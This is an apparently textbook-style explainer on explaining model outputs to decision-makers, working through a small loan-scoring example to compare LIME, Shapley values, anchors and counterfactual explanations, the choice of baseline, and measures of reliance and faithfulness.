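# Explaining model outputs to decision-makers: local approximation, human concepts and interactive explanation

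## What is an explanation of a model's output, and how can it help a decision-maker?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. The aim predates today's models. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A modern model instead consists of numerical parameters, often millions of them, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit past data. Bank employees and radiologists act on the outputs of such models, but they cannot learn why a model produced a particular output by reading its parameters. An explanation should give them some ground for accepting or disregarding the output.

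### A score on a loan officer's screen

Suppose a bank officer handles applications for personal loans. The bank's software turns each application into a row of values, called input features: income, existing debt, years in the current job, and late payments in the past two years. The model is a function that takes this row and returns an output, in this case a risk score. One applicant's score is 0.64, meaning an estimated 64% chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The software recommends refusal when the score is above the bank's threshold of 0.50. The officer sees the score and the recommendation, and then decides.

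The bank chooses the threshold. If the bank raised it to 0.70, the same score would lead to a recommendation to approve. How the model arrived at 0.64 therefore explains only part of the refusal, which also depends on the bank's policy about how much risk to accept.

The officer may also know things that the model's features leave out, for instance from a telephone call with the applicant's employer. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use separate notation for the features given to the model and those that only the person can observe. Much of the case for leaving a human in charge depends on the person having this extra information.

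### Who wants the explanation

The officer is the decision-maker, the person who acts on the model's output. The developer who built the model and the applicant the decision affects also want explanations, but for different purposes.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort these audiences by what they know and what they want in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*. Developers know a great deal about the technology but little about lending, and want to find faults in the model and improve it. Bankers and doctors know their own field well but understand the technology poorly, and want support for a decision they must make now. Customers and patients typically know little of either, and want to understand a decision or contest it. The scheme also includes auditors and compliance officers, who check the model for fairness and legality, and lets one person hold several roles.

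*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) begins with the example of a rejected applicant who wants to know why the system decided as it did, whether the decision was fair, and what could change the result. The officer has a narrower question, which is whether to follow the system's recommendation.

The interests of decision-makers and the people affected by their decisions can conflict. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, point out that companies have a commercial reason to build explanations that decision-makers can use, but much less reason to build ones that help the people affected, who might use them to challenge the company. They also note that a loan officer has a weaker legal duty to an applicant than a physician has to a patient. So an explanation could help an applicant appeal without improving the loan officer's decisions, or improve those decisions without helping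 the applicant.

### Local and global, built in and added afterwards

A local explanation concerns a single output, for example that existing debt raised this applicant's risk score more than anything else. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many inputs, for example that risk scores climb steeply once debt passes some fraction of income. Dhar and colleagues match local explanations to decision-makers and affected people, and global ones to developers and auditors. The match is loose, because decision-makers can use global knowledge too. An officer who has learned that the model does badly on self-employed applicants can use that knowledge when assessing the next one.

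Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are interpretable by design. For example, a simple scorecard adds points for each feature, and anyone can follow the addition, so the computation is also the explanation. For models too complex to read this way, a separate procedure produces a post-hoc explanation after the model is built. This adds the risk that the procedure could describe the model inaccurately.

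Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that interpretability by design removes the worry. They treat it as a claim that somebody has to check. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Some researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation of the output, and later work cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives it. (The field's own vocabulary is no help here. Some authors distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable", in ways that contradict one another, while others use the words interchangeably, as Zhong documents.)

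Three approaches to explaining outputs to decision-makers have drawn much of the research:

- Local approximation imitates the complex model in the neighbourhood of one case with a model simple enough to read.
- Concept-based explanation puts the output in terms of properties that already have human names, such as "unstable income" in a loan file; one family of systems, concept bottleneck models, computes the answer from such properties alone.
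- Interactive explanation lets the user query, vary or correct what is on the screen, for example with the "why not" and "what if" questions that Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, list among the things users ask.

A single product can combine these kinds of explanation. For example, an officer might change one value in a file and see how both the score and a local approximation change.

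### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose the officer's screen attributes the score of 0.64 to "high debt relative to income", but the score came mostly from the applicant's postcode. The officer accepts the explanation because high debt is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

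Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the worst explanation may be one that is plausible but not faithful, meaning that it convinces people but doesn't reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes such an explanation for the model's real reasoning. A less plausible explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

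A developer can easily build a system that produces such explanations by training a second component on explanations people have written and having it write a sentence for each output. The component learns which reasons people give in such cases, but its training does not require its sentences to reflect the first model's computation.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without faithfully describing the model, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though the highlighting misdescribed the model every time.

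People who need an explanation of a model cannot judge whether it is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for the task and the case at hand.

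### What an explanation could add to a decision

There is a puzzle about how an explanation could help at all. A procedure computes the explanation from the features and the prediction. Anyone who already has both, and who can reason without limit, already has everything the explanation contains. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this. Write R for the best average payoff that an ideal reasoner can reach with a given set of information. Then

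R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

and the explanation adds exactly nothing. By the same argument the prediction adds nothing either, provided the reasoner sees every feature that the model uses.

The proof assumes a reasoner who knows the true statistical relation between every possible application and its outcome, but no loan officer knows this. The result implies that an explanation helps only if it lets a person make better use of information that is already available.

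An explanation can still help the officer a lot. Suppose it shows that a debt of 30,000 accounts for most of the score, and the applicant has just shown the officer a bank statement proving that the debt was cleared last week. The score alone gave no reason for doubt, and the debt was one of forty lines in the file. With the explanation, the officer can see that the error in this line matters, and has good reason to override the recommendation. But this works only if the explanation is faithful to the model. If the score in fact came from the postcode, the outdated debt figure had little effect on it, and the officer has learned nothing about whether the score can stand.

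For an explanation to help, there must also be room for improvement. Guo and colleagues measure this as the gap between the ideal reasoner's payoff with the features and the payoff from the best single policy for everyone, such as approving all applicants. The gap depends on the task, not the explanation, and when it is small, no explanation can help much.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

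The effect on decisions comes down to two rates. Let a be the share of cases in which the model's advice is right. Then

team accuracy = a × (share of right advice that ends in a right answer) + (1 − a) × (error recovery)

where error recovery is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person still gives the right answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overriding, each as a percentage of all cases.

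A model that is right on 80 of 100 applications has a = 0.80. An officer who follows every recommendation also gets 80 right. An officer who decides correctly on 90% of the applications the model gets right, and recovers 50% of its errors, has an accuracy of 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82, two percentage points above the model alone. If error recovery falls to 30%, accuracy is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, and the bank would have made more right decisions without the officer. The table adds two more cases.

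| Officer's behaviour | Right answers when advice is right (of 80) | Right answers when advice is wrong (of 20) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| 90% and 50% | 72 | 10 | 82% |
| 90% and 30% | 72 | 6 | 78% |
| Overrides one in ten at random | 72 | 2 | 74% |
| 95% and 30% | 76 | 6 | 82% |

The officer outperforms the model only by fixing more cases than he or she spoils. If the officer fails to follow a tenth of the correct advice from a model that is 80% accurate, he or she spoils 8 cases in 100 and must fix more than 8 of the 20 errors, so error recovery has to exceed 40%. The required rate rises quickly as models improve. With the same share of correct advice lost, it is above 90% for a model that is 90% accurate. At 95% accuracy, the officer spoils 9.5 cases in 100 on average and the model makes only 5 errors, so the officer does worse than the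 model even after fixing all of them.

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. In a decision with two options, such as approve or refuse, the overreliance rate is 100% minus the error recovery rate, so an officer with a recovery rate of 50% followed the other half of the wrong advice. With more than two options, the two rates can add up to less than 100%, because a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

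Both rates matter because they can change while team accuracy stays the same. The officers in the second and last rows of the table are each right 82 times, but one follows 10 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 right ones, while the other follows 14 wrong ones and rejects 4 right ones. An explanation that only made every recommendation more persuasive could move an officer from the first pattern to the second, because plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it, supports a prediction whether or not it is correct. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although a bank may lose far more on an unpaid loan than by turning away a good customer.

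Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance differently, as following advice at an overall rate higher than the model's accuracy. By that measure, the officer in the second row, who follows 82 of 100 recommendations, over-relies slightly. The measure does not count the 8 good recommendations the officer rejected, which the case-by-case definition does. An overall rate also can't distinguish an officer who follows the 80 correct recommendations from one who follows 80 but accepts some bad ones and rejects some good ones. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell one case from another.

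*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) finds that researchers have no agreed set of measures for reliance. Some experimenters record a person's own answer before showing the model's advice, because someone who agrees with the model might have given the same answer without it. The paper also distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, an officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock may follow a model without trusting it.

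Complementary performance means that the person and the model together do better than either would alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use a weaker main definition, which requires only that the person improve on the model. Testing for the stricter sense also requires knowing the officer's accuracy without advice. If the officer alone would decide 70 cases in 100 correctly, a team result of 82 is complementary. If the officer alone would get 85 right, the team still beats the model, but the bank makes three fewer correct decisions in every hundred by showing the score.

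## How does a local approximation explain a single prediction?

An officer can correct a model's error only after noticing that something is wrong, and a score alone gives few signs of an error. Local approximation adds detail about a single case. A program makes altered versions of the applicant's file, records how the model scores them, and condenses the results into a short, readable summary. The method does not need access to the model's parameters, so it works on both neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

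Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, count LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations among the most prominent methods of this kind. LIME and SHAP give each feature a number. An anchor is a rule, and a counterfactual explanation is an altered case that would have received a different output. Strictly speaking, only LIME and one way of computing SHAP fit a local surrogate, which is a simple model that approximates the complex one near the case.

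### A model small enough to check

Suppose a bank uses a loan model with two yes-or-no features, L for late payments in the past two years and D for high debt. The bank refuses any applicant whose risk score is 0.25 or more.

| Applicant's file | Risk score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither L nor D | 0.10 | Approve |
| L only | 0.30 | Refuse |
| D only | 0.20 | Approve |
| Both L and D | 0.80 | Refuse |

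The two features interact. Late payments alone add 0.20 to the lowest score and high debt alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70, so 0.40 of the increase appears only when both are present. The applicant at the officer's desk has both. A table with four rows is easy to read without an explanation, so we can use it to compare each explanation with the whole model.

### LIME: fitting a line near the case

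In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The idea resembles drawing a tangent to a curve, since a curve that bends too much to summarise as a whole may look almost straight over a short stretch. The procedure has five steps.

1. The program describes the case as a list of parts that a person would recognise, each either present or absent. In a text the parts are words. In a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, even if the model itself works with quite different numbers.
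2. It makes altered copies of the case by removing parts at random. It deletes words from a text and greys out patches of an image.
3. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model with only a few features to the recorded outputs, so that copies with larger weights count for more.

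In symbols, the explanation of a case x is the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight is π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the case, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations with at most K features and to infinity for longer ones. Because trying every set of K features would take too long, LIME first selects K of them with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits the weights by ordinary least squares. In 2016 a laptop could explain one output of a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds, using 5,000 copies. An output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

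The loan model allows only four possible copies, counting the unaltered file, so the program can use each of them once. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting line is

g = 0.00 + 0.40 L + 0.30 D

where L and D are 1 if present and 0 if absent. For the applicant this gives 0.70, although the model's score is 0.80.

Now give the applicant's own file a weight of 1, the copies with one feature removed 0.25 each, and the copy with both removed 0.0625. LIME's formula produces these weights if each removal adds 1 to the squared distance and σ is about 0.85. The line becomes

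g = −0.156 + 0.52 L + 0.42 D

which gives 0.784 for the applicant, much closer to the true 0.80. For someone with neither feature it gives −0.156, which is impossible as a probability, but that copy has so little weight that the fit nearly ignores it. The coefficient of L rises because late payments matter more near this applicant. They add 0.60 to the score of someone with high debt and only 0.20 to the score of someone without it. Equal weights average the two effects to 0.40, while the closeness weights count the larger one four times as heavily, which gives 0.52.

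So the numbers for the same model and applicant depend on how wide a neighbourhood the developer chose. Neither line is a mistake, but an officer who sees only "late payments: 0.52" cannot tell which neighbourhood it describes.

The line can also mislead about the decision. If the officer used the second version to work out the score without the late payments, the result would be 0.264, still a refusal, but the model actually scores that file 0.20, an approval. No straight line can reproduce the interaction between L and D. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. The choice of parts also limits what can be explained. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of patches can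 explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole image.

LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. The words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a shortcut that its accuracy did not reveal, and it would probably fail on messages from elsewhere.

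### Shapley values: dividing the score

Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score, whereas LIME's weights need not add up to any particular total. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way for players to share what they had gained together. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing Shapley values, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using them to explain a model's predictions, in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach the name most people know it by, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

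The method treats features as the players. It starts from a file with no features present, adds them one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in score. That credit depends on the order in which the features are added, so the method averages it over all orders. For the loan model, starting from the applicant with neither L nor D, there are two orders, L then D and D then L.

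| Order | Credit to L | Credit to D |
|---|---|---|
| L first, then D | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| D first, then L | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The values add up to 0.70, exactly the difference between 0.80 and 0.10. In general, if v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present and there are M features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

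φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee cite three properties in favor of Shapley values. Local accuracy means that the contributions and the baseline add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if a developer changes the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its value does not fall. Given a way of treating absent features, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. LIME with equal weights also gives 0.40 and 0.30 here, but its constant is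 0.00 instead of 0.10, so its total is below the score, which violates local accuracy.

However, dividing the score hides the interaction. Shapley values split the joint effect of 0.40 equally, adding 0.20 to L's separate effect of 0.20 and 0.20 to D's separate effect of 0.10. If the applicant paid off the debt, the score would fall by 0.50, but an officer who sees "high debt: 0.30" might expect it to fall by only 0.30. Similarly, the Shapley value for late payments is 0.40, but the score would fall by 0.60 without them.

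The usual display is a waterfall chart, in which bars lead from the baseline to the score. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give a medical example. If the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%, the chart might show age adding 2 percentage points, blood pressure adding 4 and current medication subtracting 1.

### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

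The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of features. Ten features give 1,024 combinations, and forty give more than a trillion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It fits a linear model to the scores, as LIME does, but without a penalty for complexity and with the weights

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

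where C(M, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| features out of M. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the line to pass exactly through the baseline and the applicant's score. In the loan model, that fixes the constant at 0.10 and the sum of the two coefficients at 0.70. The copies with one feature each have a weight of 0.5. Of all the ways to divide 0.70, a division into 0.40 and 0.30 leaves the smallest squared errors on those two copies, so the regression recovers the Shapley values.

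*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places KernelSHAP in a general framework of local function approximation, in which methods differ by their simple model, their way of altering the case and their measure of error. KernelSHAP differs from LIME largely in how it weights the altered copies of the case. With ten features, it gives a copy with one feature present the same weight, 0.1, as a copy with nine present, and gives a copy with five present only about 0.0014. LIME would give the copy with one feature present almost no weight because it is so far from the case. So a Shapley value is local only in the sense that it explains one applicant's score. It depends on the model's behaviour from the baseline to the applicant, including on combinations of features that look nothing like the applicant's file.

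### Anchors: a rule that secures the output

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) starts from the problem that people cannot tell which other cases LIME's weights apply to. In its example, a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive weight. Someone might then expect "not" to make the model rate other reviews more positively, which is wrong for "not good".

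An anchor is an if-then rule that holds for the case and nearly guarantees the model's output. For the film review, the rule is "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". Formally, a rule A is an anchor if

precision(A) = share of altered copies satisfying A that receive the same output as the case ≥ τ

and Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Among rules that are precise enough, they prefer the one with the largest coverage, which is the share of all altered copies to which the rule applies.

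In the loan model, "late payments" is an anchor for refusal. With late payments fixed, the score is either 0.30 or 0.80, and the bank refuses at both. "High debt" is not an anchor if copies without late payments are at all common, because the model scores high debt alone at 0.20, and the bank approves at that score. The rule "late payments and high debt" also guarantees refusal but covers fewer applicants, so the method returns "late payments" alone. An officer can apply this rule to the next applicant without arithmetic, but learns nothing from it about what the model will do with applicants who have no late payments.

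The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, the program must find which of many candidate conditions gives the highest precision, and each test requires running the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm uses its runs on the candidates that might still be best, and it accepts a rule once there is statistical confidence that the rule's precision exceeds τ.

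They also tried the method on a model of 400 decision trees that predicted bad loans on the Lending Club website. For one applicant, the anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less, which was enough for the model to predict "bad loan". For another, the anchor for "good loan" was a score between 649 and 699 and a loan of $5,400 to $10,000. Cases near the model's decision boundary may need longer rules. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the program has to divide continuous features such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no suitable rule if the precision requirement is strict.

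### Counterfactual explanations: what would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000. They wrote for people affected by automated decisions, but a loan officer can use the same explanation to find the entry on which a refusal depends.

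For our applicant, removing the late payments lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.20 and changes the recommendation from refusal to approval. Removing the high debt instead lowers the score to 0.30, which is not enough to change the recommendation. Removing both would also lead to approval, but changes more than necessary. The counterfactual explanation is therefore "with no late payments, the recommendation would have been to approve".

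With many numerical features, a program has to search for the change. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired score and d measures how far x′ is from the original case. The program raises λ until the score comes close enough to y′. For d, they add up the changes in all features, after dividing each change by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. This choice tends to alter a few features and leave the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

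The choice of distance measure strongly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, the search raised the grade average to 8.4, which no student can have. With a distance that adjusted for scale, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

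One case can have several good counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering more than one. A single counterfactual that changes race proves that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not rule this out, because it describes only some of the facts the output depends on.

The method also changes features without accounting for what else would change with them. A higher income, for example, might come with a new job, and so less time in the current job. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly because one use of a counterfactual is to find errors in the file, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. This reasoning fits the officer's task well, but the simplification is a more serious problem for an applicant planning the next two years.

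In our example the anchor and the counterfactual explanation pick out the same feature, but the anchor shows what is enough to keep the refusal, while the counterfactual shows what is enough to undo it. If the bank moves its threshold, the two explanations no longer pick out the same feature.

| Refusal starts at | Anchor | Smallest change that reverses the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | L alone, or D alone | Remove both |
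| 0.25 | L alone | Remove L |
| 0.35 | L and D together | Remove either one |

The Shapley values and LIME weights of the score are the same in all three rows because neither method uses the threshold to explain a score. An officer who has to approve or refuse may need the information about the threshold that these numbers omit.

### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

So far, "absent" has meant a clean record, with no late payments and no high debt. That meaning was a choice, and it seems natural only because the features are yes-or-no. A model cannot score an applicant without an age or an income, so the program must put some value in the empty field. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that choosing this value is often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley explanation.

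Suppose the program fills the gap with values from the bank's other applicants, of whom 90% have late payments and 10% have high debt, with no link between the two. The average score in this population is 0.326, which becomes the baseline. If the program knows only that the applicant has late payments, the average score is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.35

and if it knows only about the high debt, the average is

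0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

Averaging over the two orders as before gives

L: ½ × [(0.35 − 0.326) + (0.80 − 0.74)] = 0.042

D: ½ × [(0.74 − 0.326) + (0.80 − 0.35)] = 0.432

High debt now has ten times the value of late payments, although it had the smaller value when the comparison was with a clean record. The model has not changed, and late payments alone still lead to a refusal. But nearly everyone in this population has late payments, so they do little to explain why this applicant's score is above average. High debt explains more because it is rare.

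An officer could easily draw the wrong conclusion from these values. Suppose the applicant brings a bank statement showing that the debt is gone. The debt was by far the largest bar on the chart, so the officer overrides the refusal, believing the model would now approve the application. But the model's score for the corrected file is 0.30, which is still a refusal. The explanation was accurate relative to the average applicant, but the officer needed to know which entry the decision depended on.

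There are four main ways to define absence. The table gives the Shapley values each produces for our applicant. The last three use the same population.

| Definition | What fills the empty field | Question | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | A chosen reference value, here a clean record | Why does this score differ from the reference applicant's? | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Marginal | Values from other applicants, whatever this applicant's known features are | Which inputs make the model's score differ from its average? | 0.042 | 0.432 |
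| Conditional | Values from applicants who share the known features | How much does learning each fact change the score one would expect? | 0.042 | 0.432 |
| Counterfactual | Values from applicants with a different outcome, here those the model would approve | What sets this applicant apart from those the model approves? | 0.42 | 0.27 |

When we compare the applicant with approved applicants, late payments rank first again, because no approved applicant has any. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) also describes a version that searches for a counterfactual and uses it as the baseline. If the search returns our applicant's file without the late payments, L gets 0.60 and D gets 0.

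The marginal and conditional rows agree only because L and D are independent. Suppose half of all applicants have both features and the other half have neither. Marginal Shapley values are then 0.20 for L and 0.15 for D. The program computes them by scoring applicants with only one of the two features, although none exist. Conditional Shapley values are 0.175 each. In this population, late payments imply high debt and vice versa, so the two features carry the same information and receive the same credit.

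Researchers have argued for both marginal and conditional values. *shapr* warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other, partly because computing them involves running the model on implausible combinations of features that did not appear in its training data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to conditional values because they can give credit to features the model does not use. They trained a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional method gave those seven nonzero values. If a bank had removed a protected attribute from its model, such an explanation could wrongly suggest that the attribute was still an input. They also point out that Shapley's uniqueness result does not help choose between the methods, because each definition of a feature's absence leads to its own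 set of Shapley values.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. For lending, they trained a model on Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them in turn with the population average. The model's predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking included some features that were merely correlated with those the model used. For biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and they found more of those 40 with the conditional ranking. A model may use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, but a researcher looking for causes wants to consider them all.

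The marginal version suits an officer deciding whether to accept a model's recommendation better than the conditional one, because the officer wants to know about the bank's model. If the officer wants to know what separates refusal from approval, the loan example suggests using a fixed or counterfactual baseline. Chen and colleagues did not test that comparison. They do see a use for the conditional version in detecting bias, because credit for an unused feature can reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute indirectly, through features that correlate with it.

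None of the four definitions describes what would happen in the world if the applicant paid off the debt. A developer needs assumptions about causes to predict that. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes a rough causal order, for instance that age and sex influence income and savings, which influence credit. It calls the result "interventional", which is confusing because Chen and colleagues use the same word for the marginal version.

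LIME and anchors also depend on the definition of absence. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues test an anchor by keeping the features in the rule and drawing the rest of the row from other cases, which is the marginal definition. In the population where 90% have late payments, the rule "high debt" has a precision of 90%, short of the required 95%. If the share with late payments rose to 96%, even an empty rule would pass the test, because the bank would refuse 96% of applicants whatever their debts. The explanation would then include nothing specific to this applicant, only that the model refuses almost everybody.

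### Which methods are in use in 2026

SHAP and LIME remain the usual choices for explaining single predictions from tabular data. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend both to clinical researchers and report that many people consider SHAP the "gold standard". They suggest LIME when a large number of features makes SHAP too slow. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, call Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution. They name KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP as popular implementations. TreeSHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees.

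Tools called SHAP differ in how they define an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but they proposed simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which in practice gives marginal values. The original tree method uses another distribution, which Lundberg described in an email to Sundararajan and Najmi as "the distribution generated by the tree". An officer or auditor who receives a SHAP chart should therefore ask the developer what the baseline was and how the program filled in missing features.

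Recent papers disagree about which version is the norm. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and computes it with large pretrained models for tables. The shapr package offers conditional values in both R and Python. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider conditional values hard to estimate when there are many features. Their comparison, which includes reviews by fraud analysts, leaves out causal versions because these need assumptions or extra models that often do not suit systems that must respond within milliseconds. To meet that time limit, they train a separate network to predict the Shapley values directly, so each new explanation takes one pass through the network.

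Developers can compute anchors with the original authors' code or with the open-source library Alibi, whose *Anchors* documentation page covers text, images and tables. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues generate counterfactual explanations with a program called DiCE and use the altered cases as baselines in one of their Shapley variants.

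## When can a local explanation be believed?

If a loan model has only four possible files, anyone can check an explanation against the complete table of scores. An officer using a real model sees one file, one score and one explanation, and has to work out from these how the model treats other files. Günther and colleagues posed this as a mathematical question in the first version of their paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* The later title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, states their answer.

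### What an explanation rules out

Before seeing an explanation, a user already knows something about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree with at most three levels of questions. Let F be the set of all functions that the model f could be, given that knowledge. Learning the score of one case x₀ narrows F to

F_predict = all functions g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

and learning the explanation as well narrows it to

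F_explain = all functions g in F_predict with the same explanation at x₀ as f

If F_explain and F_predict are the same set, the explanation is trivial. For example, an explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but rules out no functions. Ruling out a few odd functions doesn't help much either, so Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

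Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random noise. Draw n cases at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs, on a scale from −1 to 1, best match the labels. The complexity is the average quality of that match over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

where σᵢ is the label of case xᵢ. A set containing a single function has complexity 0, because on average it agrees with random labels no more than it disagrees. A set that can fit every possible labelling has complexity 1. The set of all constant functions, tried on two cases, comes out at 0.5, since a constant can match both labels when the coins agree and gains nothing when they differ.

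### The slope at one point

The gradient is the easiest explanation to analyse. It gives the slope of the score with respect to each feature at x₀. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who score above 0.50. An applicant who owes 30,000 has a score of 0.64, and the slope is 0.01 per additional thousand of debt. The officer wants to know what the model would recommend if the debt were 10,000. Extending the slope in a straight line gives a score of 0.44, which would mean approval.

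But the slope describes the score only over an arbitrarily short stretch around a debt of 30,000. A smooth curve can pass through 0.64 at that point with a slope of 0.01 and still reach any score at a debt of 10,000. To conclude anything about the score at 10,000, the officer needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per thousand, the score at a debt h thousand lower is within βh²/2 of the straight-line estimate.

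| Largest change in slope per thousand | Possible score at a debt of 10,000 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a straight line) | 0.44 | Approve |
| 0.0002 | 0.40 to 0.48 | Approve |
| 0.002 | 0.04 to 0.84 | Unknown |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | Unknown |

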